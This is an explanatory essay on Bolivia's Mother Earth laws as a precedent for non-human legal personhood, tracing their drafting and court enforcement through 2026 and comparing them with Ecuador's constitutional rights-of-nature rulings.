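# Bolivia's Mother Earth laws as a precedent for non-human legal personhood

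## What Bolivia's two Mother Earth laws say

Bolivia has two statutes that treat nature as a holder of rights. President Evo Morales signed the first, the *Law of the Rights of Mother Earth* (2010), or Law 071, on 21 December 2010. On 15 October 2012 he signed the second, the *Ley Marco de la Madre Tierra y Desarrollo Integral para Vivir Bien* (2012) (Framework Law of Mother Earth and Integral Development for Living Well), or Law 300, passed by the national parliament, the Asamblea Legislativa Plurinacional. Ecuador put rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, but Bolivia was the first country to create them by ordinary statute, as Puder (2025) notes in *Convivencia of the Third Kind*. Rights of nature are legal rights that belong to ecosystems, species or nature as a whole. They are distinct from the human right to a healthy environment, which Bolivia also has.

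People now cite the two laws when arguing about what else could hold rights, including AI systems. They tend to conflate three questions: whether the law can give an entity rights, whether anyone enforces those rights, and whether the entity deserves them. The wording of the laws is mostly relevant to the first question, and even there the answer isn't simple.

### Some legal terms, and Stone's test

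A *legal person* is an entity, such as a human being or a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. *Subject of rights* (sujeto de derecho) is the Latin American term for an entity that holds rights. It implies less than *legal person*, because a subject of rights need not be able to own land or sign a contract. *Standing* is the right to bring a case to court, for oneself or for another. A *guardian* acts legally on behalf of a rights holder that cannot act for itself, as a parent does for a baby.

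Unlike legal personhood, *moral standing* doesn't depend on the law. Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. On most views a company has none, even though it is a legal person. Enslaved people in 1800 had hardly any legal standing, but they mattered morally as much as anyone else.

A legislature can write the word "rights" into a statute without changing much, so it helps to have a test. Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, supplied one in a 1972 article, *Should Trees Have Standing?*, which argued for giving legal rights to forests, rivers and oceans. For a thing to hold legal rights, on Stone's account:

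- an action can go to court at the thing's own behest (through a guardian, if need be);
- the court counts injury to the thing itself when it decides whether to grant relief;
- the relief runs to the thing's benefit.

A stream under traditional property law meets none of the three criteria. Only the landowner downstream can sue, the court measures the landowner's losses, and the landowner may keep the money and leave the stream polluted.

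### From the constitution to the Unity Pact's bill

Bolivia's laws came out of a decade of fights over natural resources. Mass protests over water in 2000 and gas in 2003 led to the election of Morales, the country's first Indigenous president, in December 2005. They then also led to a new constitution, which 61 per cent of voters approved in January 2009. *Living in Harmony with Nature?* (Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé, 2018) describes what followed.

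Bolivia's constitution gives everyone a right to a healthy, protected and balanced environment and extends the exercise of that right to future generations and "other living things", but it gives nature itself no rights. It lets any person go to court to defend environmental rights. It also makes the industrialisation and sale of natural resources a state priority. Both the environmental protections and the priority on resources carried over into the statutes.

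In April 2010 Bolivia hosted the World People's Conference on Climate Change and the Rights of Mother Earth at Tiquipaya, near Cochabamba. The conference produced a draft Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth and asked the United Nations General Assembly to adopt it. The draft goes further than anything Bolivia later enacted. It declares Mother Earth "a living being" and gives rights to all beings, without distinction between "organic and inorganic". It defines "being" to cover ecosystems, species and other *natural* entities, so "inorganic" includes rocks and rivers but nothing manufactured. The rights also vary with the kind of being that holds them.

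The job of turning this into Bolivian law fell to the Unity Pact, an alliance that the country's largest Indigenous and peasant organisations had formed in 2004. The result was the Pacto de Unidad's *Anteproyecto de Ley de la Madre Tierra* (2010), a 49-page bill from November of that year. Much of it is cosmology. (It starts with the Big Bang.) But it also had teeth:

- Mother Earth is a "sujeto de derecho", with fourteen rights, among them freedom from nuclear power and from dams and other megaprojects that upset ecosystems.
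- Scientific uncertainty about harm is enough to suspend a project indefinitely, and authorities must resolve doubtful cases in nature's favour.
- Mining, oil and logging may not touch sacred sites, land near water sources or fragile areas. One clause bans them in protected areas outright; a later one allows new projects there if the local population consents.
- Affected communities must consent before any mine, road, oil project or logging operation can start.
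- Crimes against Mother Earth carry at least five years in prison, and the grave ones thirty years without pardon.

Derrick Hindery, who has written on the politics of Bolivia's pipelines, judged that the bill would have blocked many of the extractive projects that the government was planning. Members of the Assembly had signed an agreement to defend the text, but according to Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé, the government feared that the bill would strengthen opposition to its development plans, which included a highway through a national park. On 7 December 2010 the Assembly passed a short extract instead. Members of the Pact believed the Assembly had rushed so that the government would have something to show at that month's climate conference in Cancún. The government replied that a fuller law would follow.

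### Law 071: a rights holder that includes its own citizens

Law 071 has ten articles. Article 3 defines Mother Earth as a "living dynamic system", an indivisible community of all life systems and living creatures, which share a common destiny. The definition includes human beings. The article adds that Mother Earth is sacred in the worldviews of Indigenous and peasant peoples. *Understanding the Rights of Nature* (Tănăsescu 2022) points out that the law never uses the word Pachamama, the name of the Andean earth being, although Morales used it interchangeably with "Mother Earth" in speeches. So the law records a belief about sacredness but does not base the rights on it. It also does not base them on a capacity to feel or to have interests, and it offers very little theory of moral standing.

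The legal status is in Article 5. To protect its rights, Mother Earth "adopts the character of a collective subject of public interest", and Mother Earth and all its components, human communities included, hold the rights in the law. A river is a component, so a river holds rights as well. (The English version that Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé quote drops the word "subject", which is unfortunate, because that word is what carries the legal status.)

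Mother Earth is perhaps a legal person in the thinnest sense, as something that can hold a right in its own name, but there are good reasons to hesitate before calling it one. The Unity Pact's bill used the established phrase, "sujeto de derecho", and the Assembly enacted a vaguer one with no settled meaning. Nothing in the law lets Mother Earth own property, make a contract or answer for a debt. Article 9 places duties toward Mother Earth on "natural and legal persons, public or private", a group that plainly does not include Mother Earth itself. The law also doesn't appoint anyone whose acts count as Mother Earth's own, as a board's decisions count as a company's.

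Puder divides the world's laws along this line. In a "nature rights" model, which Puder finds in Bolivia and Ecuador, nature at large has rights and nearly any citizen may invoke them. In a "legal personhood" model, a statute makes one bounded place into something like a corporation and names its guardians, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River. Bolivia's Mother Earth covers the whole living world, including everyone who might sue or be sued. "Subject of rights" describes it better than an unqualified "legal person", which suggests powers that the text does not grant.

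Under Article 6, all Bolivians, as members of the community that makes up Mother Earth, exercise the rights set out in the law in a way compatible with their own individual and collective rights. Where rights conflict, the solution must not "affect irreversibly the functionality of the life systems". Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé call this a clear presumption in favour of Mother Earth, but it looks more like a minimum protection, because it excludes only irreversible damage and leaves reversible damage open to argument.

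They are also troubled by a principle in Article 2 that the interest of society prevails in all human activities, which they read as putting humans first. But that interest prevails over any acquired right, and it does so "in the framework of the rights of Mother Earth". An existing mining concession seems to be an acquired right, so a court could just as easily use the clause against the mining company.

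Article 7 lists seven rights: to life, to the diversity of life, to water, to clean air, to balance, to restoration, and to live free from pollution. The right to life covers the integrity of life systems and their capacity to regenerate, so killing a cow does not violate it. The right to water covers the preservation of water cycles in the quantity and quality life systems need. The right to restoration covers timely and effective repair of damage caused by humans. Each of these definitions describes a condition of a system that a hydrologist or an ecologist could in principle measure.

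Article 10 requires Bolivia to create a Mother Earth Ombudsman to monitor compliance, and leaves the office's structure and powers to a special law. The office is the closest thing in the statute to a guardian, but Bolivia had still not created it when Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé wrote in 2018.

### Law 300: rights alongside mines

The fuller law, Law 300, followed two years later with 58 articles and a focus on "integral development". This is a continuing process of building the material, social and spiritual conditions for Living Well (Vivir Bien), the Indigenous-derived ideal of a life in balance with others and with nature. Article 4 lists four groups of rights: those of Mother Earth, those of Indigenous and other communities, those of the Bolivian people, and the right of the population to live in a just society without poverty. None of these rights, including Mother Earth's,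 may stand above the others.

The law allows components of Mother Earth to serve as natural resources under conditions of sustainable development (Article 5). The state must promote their industrialisation, within the limits of the rights and aims in the law (Article 10). Article 26 provides for the exploration, extraction, refining and sale of minerals, oil and gas, using the cleanest suitable technology and aiming to reduce damage as far as possible. Companies must restore the sites they work, while small miners and cooperatives share this duty with the state. Even the "absolute" ban on converting forest land to other uses has an exception for projects of national interest and public utility.

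The law is stricter on liability, at least in tone. Whoever directly causes damage must restore the place to something close to its earlier condition, or the state does the work and recovers the cost (Article 11). If several parties did the damage and nobody can separate their shares, each is liable for the whole (Article 43). Crimes relating to Mother Earth have no time limit for prosecution and allow no suspended sentence, and repeat offenders face the gravest penalty increased by a third (Article 44). But Article 44 defines no such crimes, so a prosecutor would have to find the offence elsewhere, and Article 42 leaves the types of liability to a further law.

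Under Article 39, public authorities, the public prosecutor, the ombudsman and the Agro-environmental Court (Bolivia's highest court for land, forest, water and environmental cases) *must* start proceedings to protect Mother Earth's rights. The court's inclusion is odd, since it may end up hearing the case. People directly affected by the harm *may* start proceedings, and anyone else who learns of a violation must report it to the competent authorities. Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé take this to restrict who can approach the ombudsman, but the article restricts only who can sue, and anyone can still complain to the ombudsman. Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé are correct that the limit on who can sue is hard to reconcile with the constitution, which lets any person go to court in defence of environmental rights.

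Most of the Unity Pact's organisations rejected the resulting law, partly because of how it was written. Pro-government legislators and officials wrote most of it without using the Pact's bill, and they excluded several of the groups that had drafted that bill. The Pact's members withdrew, citing irreconcilable differences, and only a few organisations that had broken away from the Pact stayed in the process.

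Law 300 also weakened or dropped several provisions of the Unity Pact's bill. It replaced binding consent with prior consultation, and the indefinite moratorium with a general duty to prevent harm. Its seventeen principles omit the rule that doubt be resolved in nature's favour. The Unity Pact had defined Living Well as an alternative to "capitalism, modernity and development", but Law 300 removes development from that definition and keeps the other two terms.

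But the government had an apparently sincere case. Bolivia was poor, gas and minerals were the quickest source of public money, and the 2009 constitution, which the same movements had fought for, required the state to redistribute the surplus. Article 18 of Law 300 directs the wealth from natural resources towards a society without material poverty and gives priority to small producers and the community economy. Someone who thinks a child's schooling matters at least as much as an intact hillside can read "no right above the others" as fair. Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé, who call the law a wolf in sheep's clothing, concede that the dilemma has no obvious practical solution. They suggest ecotourism and renewable energy but do not estimate how much either could earn. The objection that is harder to answer is that the law gives no method for weighing the four groups of rights against each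 other, so in practice whoever issues the permits decides how to balance them.

### A mine and a river

Suppose a zinc mine with a valid permit lets acid water run into a river. The fish die, and a village downstream can no longer irrigate its fields.

The villagers can sue because the harm affects them directly. The municipality, the environment ministry and the public prosecutor must act, each within its own powers. Under Law 300, a student in La Paz who reads about the spill only has a duty to report it, but the student could try to sue under the constitution's any-person clause. Once one case is under way, Article 40 bars a second over the same facts, and the others can only join as interested third parties.

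The villagers would base their claim on the rights to water, to restoration and to live free from pollution in Article 7 of Law 071. They would also cite Article 27 of Law 300, which requires extractive industries to treat their water and minimise contamination. The company would reply that it has a permit, that the state has a duty to promote industry, and that no right stands above the others. The court would use the conflict rule in Article 6 of Law 071 to settle the dispute. If the river would recover once the company built a treatment plant, the court could let the mine keep operating on the condition that it built one. If the metals would ruin the river permanently, the court could not lawfully accept that outcome, however many jobs the mine provided.

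The main remedy is restoration. The company cleans up the spill, or the state does and bills the company. The company could also face administrative penalties, and it could be prosecuted at any later date if another statute makes the spill a crime. The villagers' claim for their lost harvest is separate and for their own benefit.

On paper, the example meets Stone's second condition, because the injury is damage to the water cycle and the life systems that depend on it, and the claim would stand even if no farmer had lost money. It also meets the third, because restoration benefits the river (compensation for the harvest would not). The first condition is doubtful, because people can invoke the river's rights but nobody has the specific job of doing so on its behalf. The ombudsman who might have had that job existed only in the text of Article 10 for at least the law's first seven years.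 In the example, the villagers fill the gap because their interests happen to coincide with the river's. If the same mine were in an empty valley, under a ministry that wanted the zinc, Law 300 would give private citizens only a duty to report. They would still have the any-person clause in the constitution, which protects the environmental rights of people and "other living things", but a court would first have to decide whether a river is a living thing.

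## How the laws have been enforced in Bolivia

The Mother Earth Ombudsman would be best placed to sue over a spill in an uninhabited valley, but Bolivia had still not created the office by 2024, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. It is unclear whether the office exists now, but it played no visible part in the main cases of 2025 and 2026. An opposition politician, a park ranger and several Indigenous organisations were among those who brought them. In July 2026, the human-rights ombudsman asked a court to halt oil drilling.

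Enforcement of Bolivia's Mother Earth laws has depended on whoever was willing to sue. The government also made enforcement harder by passing laws that conflicted with their aims during much of the 2010s.

### A highway, mines and oil wells

In 2011, months after signing Law 071, Morales's government began building a highway through the Isiboro Sécure National Park and Indigenous Territory (TIPNIS) without consulting the people who live there. Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé recount the dispute that followed. Indigenous people and environmentalists marched for two months, and the authorities harshly suppressed the protest. In October 2011 the government gave in and enacted a law that declared the park pristine and stopped the road. But coca growers in the area wanted the road, and in 2012 another law ordered a consultation. The government reported that 80 per cent of the communities it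 consulted backed the highway, though a later evaluation found a series of irregularities. The vice-president conceded in 2014 that the project would have to wait, but Morales revived it in 2015. In August 2017 a third law repealed the 2011 one and opened the park to the highway and to resource extraction.

Law 071 was in force throughout, but the rights of Mother Earth seem to have played little part in the march that stopped the road or the new statute that restarted it.

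Bolivia's Mother Earth laws are ordinary statutes, whereas Ecuador put the rights of nature in its constitution. This is a weakness because a later Assembly can pass a law that ignores Law 300, even though Law 300 is supposed to take precedence over other laws on natural resources. The Mining Law of May 2014, Law 535, authorises mining in protected areas, preserves existing concessions and lets their holders use water without a further licence to protect the water. A year later, Supreme Decree 2366 opened the 22 national parks and dozens of other protected areas to exploratory drilling for oil and gas. A decree ranks below a statute, so in principle someone could have challenged this one under Law 300, but that law's clauses promoting oil and gas would have given the government a decent defence.

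Several other laws make it easier to clear forest. *Las medidas de reparación ecocéntrica y el artículo 113 de la Constitución* (Ramírez Cruz, 2025), a study of how Bolivian courts respond to environmental damage, covers a group of these laws that critics call the "incendiary package". Law 741, for example, authorises clearing on plots of up to 20 hectares, and Law 1171 regulates, and so permits, burning.

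### What the fires do and don't show

In 2024 fires burned 12.6 million hectares of Bolivia, more than a tenth of the country. The previous record, from 2019, was 5.3 million. Ramírez Cruz cites a higher count for 2024 of 14 million hectares, more than half of it in forest.

These figures don't measure the effect of the Mother Earth laws. Burned area includes grassland, and some burned forest grows back, so burned area is not the same as forest loss. Dry conditions, the clearing laws, and the expansion of soy and cattle all made the fires worse. Nobody knows how much would have burned without Laws 071 and 300, and a small protective effect would be undetectable in a year like 2024. The figures do show that the laws did not adequately protect Bolivia's forests.

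### The courts before 2025

Rights-of-nature lawsuits came late. In February 2021 an agro-environmental court ruled in favour of 44 trees in the path of a planned vehicle corridor and suspended the project because it did not respect the rights of Mother Earth. As the Heinrich Böll Foundation points out, the court did not explain what those rights mean, so the order gave later judges very little guidance.

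Bolivia's Constitutional Court, which decides whether laws and official acts respect the constitution, had been making encouraging remarks since 2012, though they required nothing of the government. In two rulings that year, the court referred to an "ecological constitution" and called Mother Earth a collective subject of public interest, the wording used in Law 071.

Some later rulings included orders, and Ramírez Cruz compares these with the findings of the Comptroller General, the state auditor. In December 2022 the Constitutional Court asked for an audit of the clean-up of the Huanuni river basin, which mining had polluted. The auditor found in 2024 that the responsible bodies had met seven of their 25 specific objectives. In June 2023 the court ordered the authorities to set up fire prevention and early warning, and the record fires occurred the next year.

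The most useful ruling for nature's rights is probably 1326/2023-S1, from December 2023, which granted preventive protection to the Beni river. The court cited both Mother Earth laws and held that damage to the ecological balance is enough to trigger constitutional protection, even without an injury to any person's rights. This reasoning is close to Stone's second condition, injury to the thing itself. Six months later, citing freedom of enterprise and the need to raise money, the same court struck down a clause of Law 300 that excluded carbon markets from the financing of environmental functions.

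A constitutional chamber in La Paz went further in October 2024. It declared the fire crisis an "unconstitutional state of affairs", a Colombian doctrine for mass rights violations caused by structural failures of the state. It ordered an ecological pause and banned changing the use of burned land. It also applied the rule that doubts should be resolved in nature's favour, which the Assembly had left out of Law 300. According to Ramírez Cruz, people kept settling and farming the burned land anyway.

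### The jaguar and the fires

In 2025 the Agro-environmental Court itself began to issue precautionary measures, which are orders that stop or prevent harm before any final judgment.

The first case concerned jaguar hunting in the San Matías reserve, near Brazil. A hunting outfit had allegedly charged foreign clients up to $50,000 to kill a jaguar there, and at least five jaguars died in 2023 and 2024. In February 2025 an opposition deputy, María René Álvarez, filed a complaint together with a park ranger and an environmental lawyer (EcoAméricas, *Historic Bolivian habitat-protection ruling challenged*, 2025). According to Ramos (2025), the court had never admitted this type of action before.

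On 23 April, after a hearing of more than five hours, the court issued twelve orders (Echave Mallea, 2025, *Conozca las 12 disposiciones emitidas para la protección del jaguar*, Visión 360). It suspended agricultural burning across the country and halted extractive activities on protected and Indigenous lands. It told the environment ministry to upgrade the jaguar's conservation status, gave the education ministry 90 days to plan better teaching on biodiversity, and asked the Assembly to set up a conservation fund. It also named seven people who needed protection because they had reported wildlife crime (EU SEE, *Court decision sets precedent for the protection of environmental defenders*).

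The court's overall aim was to guarantee the rights of nature. Ramírez Cruz adds that the court recognised animals as sentient and valued the jaguar apart from its use to the ecosystem. The court went beyond Law 071 by recognising animal sentience.

By July the environment ministry, the forest and land authority and the national parks service had all asked the court to annul the decision. Chávez (2025) reports that a professional body of forestry engineers called this a serious step backwards. The agencies argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and that these were matters for the legislature or the executive. Their argument had some merit. Environmental suits normally start in local agro-environmental courts, whose decisions the Agro-environmental Court reviews, but it had taken this one directly. It is also unusual for a land court to supervise school syllabuses. On 30 July the court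 lifted the burning ban except in jaguar conservation areas, protected areas and forest reserves, and kept everything else in force. The farm sector's dislike of the ban probably helped prompt the government's challenge.

The fire orders grew partly out of this case. On 14 August the court ordered urgent action against the risk of fire in Noel Kempff Mercado National Park. It issued wider precautionary measures on forest fires on 29 August and 8 September, and the September resolution told the Comptroller General to audit firefighting spending and its results. Ramírez Cruz found little compliance, with the state still opaque about its spending, deforestation still rising, and the executive resisting judicial scrutiny. The court has no specialist unit to monitor compliance with its orders.

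### Two rivers and a blocked one

The court's first river order suspended all mining on the Madre de Dios, in the northern Amazon, outside the squares that the mining authority had approved. The second concerned the Tuichi, which runs through Madidi National Park. After an application in May 2025, the court declared the Tuichi and its ecosystem subjects of rights and suspended mining in and around the river, according to Soruco, in *Tribunal Agroambiental recognizes the Tuichi River as a subject of rights*. It found that machinery had altered the riverbed, that miners had destroyed forest along the banks, and that the water was contaminated. It also asked for an expert report on the damage within 30 days. (The order carries the date 30 September 2025, a Tuesday, though Soruco has the court ruling on a Friday.)

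In a separate suit against a mining cooperative called Virgen del Rosario, a local judge also ordered a halt to mining on the Tuichi, with soldiers to guard the park. Ruth Alípaz, an Indigenous leader who had campaigned against the mining, was wary of the soldiers and pointed to abuses against Indigenous women and children in Peru (IRFA Bolivia, *Contiocap afirma que fallos en defensa del Madidi es ambiguo*). The orders did not keep the miners away. El Diario (2026) reported that residents of Apolo saw a truck carrying an excavator towards the riverside community of Virgen del Rosario in January 2026. Later that year, Alípaz told Mercado that gold mining on the river was continuing (*Ruth Alípaz*).

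Precautionary measures are provisional, but a case over the San Lorenzo river, in the eastern lowlands, reached judgment. More than a decade ago, structures serving a cattle ranch blocked the river, and nearby Indigenous communities that lost the flow of water went to court. On 27 November 2025 the agro-environmental court at Roboré ordered the structures demolished and the river returned to its natural course within ten days. Erbol's *A un año de una sentencia histórica* (2026) reported that the river was still blocked a year later. Erbol's *Alertan que magistrada intentaría privilegiar infraestructuras sin licencia ambiental* (2026) reported that an appeal to the Agro-environmental Court had been stalled since March.

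In July 2026 the human-rights ombudsman asked a court to temporarily halt an exploratory well that Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, was drilling at Tariquía in the south. The court refused, as Erbol's *Tariquía* (2026) reports. It ordered Petrobras only to publicise its environmental impact study, within 30 days according to eju.tv's *Tariquía* (2026).

### The September 2026 order and the Paz government

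After President Rodrigo Paz took office in November 2025, his government made a deal with the national federation of mining cooperatives that offered them gold-mining rights on easy terms. On 30 April 2026 the mining ministry issued Resolution 069/2026. Mercado reports that, for cooperatives, it removed the requirements for an environmental licence and prior consultation of the affected communities. Three weeks later the regulator of cooperatives suspended mining paperwork for Madidi. Alípaz, a critic of the government, described this as late compliance with the Tuichi order.

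On 25 September 2026 the Agro-environmental Court issued its broadest order on mining so far, for the zones that mining had affected, chiefly along the Madidi, Madre de Dios and Tuichi rivers. Erbol's *Tribunal Agroambiental ordena al Gobierno presentar un plan para intervenir zonas afectadas* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Four ministries and the parks service had ten days from notification to present a plan for the affected areas, and fifteen more to start carrying it out.
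- The authorities had to stop accepting, processing and granting applications for mining contracts there.
- The mining authority had 60 days to check gold operations with existing rights and suspend any that could not show an environmental licence.
- The regulator of cooperatives had to stop registering gold cooperatives that work on these rivers.
- The health ministry had to study Indigenous communities' exposure to mercury, which miners use to extract gold, and send out mobile health teams within ten working days.

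The licence check conflicts with the April resolution. The ministry had told cooperatives they could work without an environmental licence, but the court then made the licence a condition of staying open. The court's president, Roxana Chávez Rodas, said she would refer non-compliance to the public prosecutor. In Los Tiempos' *Tribunal Agroambiental instruye intervención en áreas afectadas por la minería* (2026), she repeated that the ministries had to carry out their plan as well as write it.

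In July 2025, Indigenous organisations asked a local court for preventive measures against illegal gold mining along 184 kilometres of the Madre de Dios river. Fourteen months later they still had no decision, so they gave the miners until 30 September 2026 to leave. Mongabay Latam's *Bolivia* (2026) describes the evidence behind the ultimatum, which came from 376 hair samples from the river's basin. Researchers found a mean of 2.8 parts per million of mercury, against a World Health Organization limit of 1. Asobal, the main mining cooperative, replied that it had held legal working areas since 2008 and provided jobs, and that the pollution came from illegal mines upstream in Peru.

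After the deadline passed, Indigenous authorities carried out an inspection. They counted 270 mining rafts, all idle, though they suspected that the crews worked at night. An organisation that helped with the inspection counted about 200 on the stretch it covered and estimated that 95 per cent operated in areas closed to mining. Erbol's *Líder indígena denuncia la presencia de más de 200 balsas mineras* (2026) reports that the eviction originally intended did not go ahead because the police, prosecutors, environment ministry, mining authority and regional governments gave no support. Later in October, Indigenous groups from San Buenaventura were still opposing more than 20 mining applications beside Madidi, according to M.G. (2026) in *Minería en Bolivia*. It is unclear whether the ministries ever filed their plan.

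### Did the judges need nature's rights?

Judges mostly didn't need the Mother Earth laws to hear environmental cases. Law 025, which organises Bolivia's courts, dates from June 2010, six months before Law 071. The relevant article, reproduced in Fundación Solón's guide to environmental lawsuits, *TUNUPA N° 123* (2026), lets agro-environmental judges hear cases to prevent pollution or damage to the environment and biodiversity, and cases that seek restoration afterwards. It doesn't require a human victim. Together with the constitution's clause allowing any person to sue in defence of the environment, the article comes close to satisfying all three of Stone's conditions without mentioning a right of nature. A judge hardly needs the Mother Earth laws to stop an unlicensed gold mine, and the mercury orders could rest on the right to health or on the Minamata Convention, the international treaty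 on mercury.

Of the two rivers, the court declared only the Tuichi a subject of rights, according to Soruco. The Tuichi also received stronger protection. Its order suspended mining in and around the river, while the Madre de Dios order exempted operations inside approved squares. The declaration may explain the difference, but the Tuichi also runs through a national park, which would be a good reason for stricter treatment under ordinary conservation law.

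The jaguar case is a better candidate for one in which the rights made a difference. A court concerned only with poaching would probably not have ordered a nationwide halt to burning and a new school curriculum. Treating the whole habitat as a rights holder gives a judge a reason to address every cause of harm at once. The rights probably made the court more ambitious, even if they gave it no new powers. The breadth of its orders also exposed it to the government's complaint about jurisdiction.

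### Window-dressing or a slow start?

Villavicencio Calzadilla and Kotzé suspect that the laws served to disguise continuing environmental destruction. Morales gained much prestige abroad as a defender of Mother Earth, including the title "World Hero of Mother Earth" from the UN General Assembly in 2009, but at home his government did not create the ombudsman and left the conflicting laws in place. It's hard to find much evidence against their suspicion for the years up to 2018, when they wrote.

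The counterargument is that rights can be enforced long after they become law. On this view, judges began using the Mother Earth laws after about a decade, which fits the sequence of cases from the 44 trees to the Beni, the jaguar and the Tuichi. Both readings could be true, since a government can pass a law for show and a judge can later enforce it as written.

Another possible explanation for the delay is procedural. The Assembly was supposed to write a code of procedure for the agro-environmental courts by 2012 and, as Fundación Solón notes, had still not done so fourteen years after the 2009 constitution. The Agro-environmental Court approved its own guide to environmental cases in September 2020, and the order for the 44 trees followed five months later, though the timing may be a coincidence. The 2024 fires and the mercury findings may also have influenced judges in 2025 more than any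 statute did.

The slow-start reading also needs evidence that the court orders change what people do, and so far there is little. The clearest example is the regulator's suspension of paperwork for Madidi in May 2026, because a state body changed its conduct and even a critic attributed the change to the court. The rafts on the Madre de Dios and the barrier on the San Lorenzo are counterexamples. The mining authority's 60-day period for checking licences ends around December 2026, and the number of mines it suspends will be better evidence of the orders' effect than another declaration that a river has rights.

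## Ecuador's constitutional rights of nature in court

Ecuador recognized rights of nature only two years before Bolivia, but its courts have used them far more. Kauffman and Martin (2023), in *How Ecuador's Courts Are Giving Form and Force to Rights of Nature*, counted 55 lawsuits that invoked them by early 2022. The constitution's wording explains part of the difference, but plaintiffs suing on nature's behalf did not begin to win in the country's highest court until the constitution had been in force for a decade.

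### Five articles, and how they differ from Bolivia's laws

Nearly 64 per cent of voters approved Ecuador's constitution in 2008, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Five articles set out nature's position:

- Article 10 makes nature a subject of whatever rights the constitution recognises for it.
- Article 71 entitles nature, "or Pacha Mama", to full respect for its existence and for the maintenance and regeneration of its cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Any person, community, people or nationality may demand that public authorities uphold these rights.
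- Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation due to people who depend on the damaged ecosystem.
- Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could drive species extinct, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles.
- Article 74 gives people a right to benefit from natural wealth in order to live well.

The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022) contains a test, absent from Bolivia's Law 300, for when people may still use nature. The use must serve good living without endangering future generations' good living, and it must do the least harm possible. The worse the damage, the more important the benefit has to be.

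The biggest difference in design is that Article 71 of Ecuador's constitution, unlike Bolivia's Mother Earth laws, binds the legislature, so a statute that violates it is unconstitutional. In September 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down a clause of the national environmental law that allowed unspecified "other productive activities" in mangroves, partly because it violated the mangroves' rights.

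Ecuador and Bolivia differ less than they seem to on who may sue on nature's behalf. Anyone in Ecuador can sue under Article 71 over a spill in an uninhabited valley, and the any-person clause in Bolivia's constitution might allow the same suit there. Neither country has a working guardian for nature, so both depend on volunteers to bring cases.

The two countries also use different courts. Bolivia sends environmental cases to specialist agro-environmental judges. Ecuadorian plaintiffs usually file a protection action, a suit over the violation of constitutional rights, which a local judge hears first and a provincial court hears on appeal. These judges may know little about ecology, and a chamber for criminal and traffic cases heard one of the appeals described below. But the Constitutional Court can select a decided case, review it and issue a precedent that binds everyone.

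### Vilcabamba and Mirador

The first successful case concerned the Vilcabamba river. The provincial government of Loja had widened a road along the river and dumped rock and soil in the water, and two landowners downstream sued on the river's behalf. On 30 March 2011, the provincial court found that the government had violated nature's rights and ordered it to repair the damage. Morales Naranjo (2025) notes in *Constitutionalism of Nature* that the court didn't explain what those rights contain. Someone later complained to the Constitutional Court that the government had not obeyed an order to clean up "the Loja River", which appears to be the same river, but the court rejected the complaint.

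In 2013, a provincial court rejected a challenge to Mirador, Ecuador's first and largest open-pit mine. As Kauffman and Martin explain, judges at the time generally held that a project with its impact assessment and licence in order did not violate nature's rights. That made the rights almost redundant, since a project without a licence was already illegal. The mine started production in 2019.

In the same year, two provincial courts abandoned this reasoning. One case concerned the Piatúa river, where an electricity company held a 40-year concession and an environmental permit. The court in Pastaza found that the concession had cut the river's flow to less than a tenth. It ruled that this violated the river's rights, even though the company and the ministries had followed the procedure.

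### Los Cedros

The Constitutional Court of Ecuador took the same position in *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021), on Los Cedros, a cloud forest in the north-west that the state had protected since 1994. The ruling sets out the history. In March 2017 the mining ministry granted the state mining company, ENAMI, two concessions of nearly 5,000 hectares each. That December the environment ministry approved initial exploration with a registration, the permit for low-impact, low-risk projects. The municipality of Cotacachi sued in November 2018, and a local judge dismissed the case after eight days as "a strictly administrative matter". On appeal, the provincial court found only that the authorities had failed to consult the affected communities.

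In November 2021 the Constitutional Court found a violation of the Los Cedros forest's own rights. It started from the idea that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people, then applied the precautionary principle, which requires the state to act if an activity could cause serious, irreversible damage and scientists are unsure of the consequences. Los Cedros is home to the endangered spider monkey and many species that live nowhere else. Because extinction is irreversible, the uncertainty counted against the mine, and the company had to show that mining would do no harm.

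The court annulled the permits. ENAMI had to remove its equipment and reforest the areas it had affected, and the authorities had to draw up a new management plan with public participation. The ruling bans mining in protected forests only where it threatens a fragile ecosystem's ability to sustain itself or could cause an extinction.

Lawyers told Kauffman and Martin that ordinary environmental law probably couldn't have produced annulments like this one. The provincial court had already suspended the project over the lack of consultation, but the government could have fixed that by consulting people and reissuing the permit. It can't fix a risk of extinction that way, so nature's rights probably made the protection more durable.

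*"Mother Nature" Has Legal Rights In Ecuador* (Hale, 2025) reports that the ruling forced the mining companies out. This is a much better result than Bolivia's courts have had on the Tuichi river, but the order was also easier to enforce because ENAMI was a single state company at the exploration stage, with no production to lose.

### Estrellita

Estrellita was a chorongo, or woolly monkey. Ana Burbano, a librarian in the city of Ambato, kept her at home for 18 years from the age of one month. In September 2019 officials acting on an anonymous tip seized the monkey and took her to a zoo, where she died within a month. Nobody told Burbano about the death, and in December she filed for habeas corpus, the remedy against unlawful detention, and asked for Estrellita back.

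In January 2022 the Constitutional Court of Ecuador held that animals are subjects of rights and that Estrellita's rights to life and integrity had been violated in several ways. It criticised the 18 years she spent in a human home. It also criticised the officials, who obtained a search warrant for the house but never assessed how removal would affect a monkey raised among people. The court refused habeas corpus because Estrellita had died and the request was by then for her body, and it found that no reparation was possible.

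Montes Franceschini and Stilt (2023) write in *Estrellita the Woolly Monkey and the Ecuadorian Constitutional Court* that, until this ruling, Ecuador's rights of nature had protected animals as species and not as individuals. The court held that the rights apply at every level of ecological organisation, from the single organism to the biosphere. It therefore found a violation even though one monkey's death in a zoo has no measurable effect on a forest or on woolly monkeys in general.

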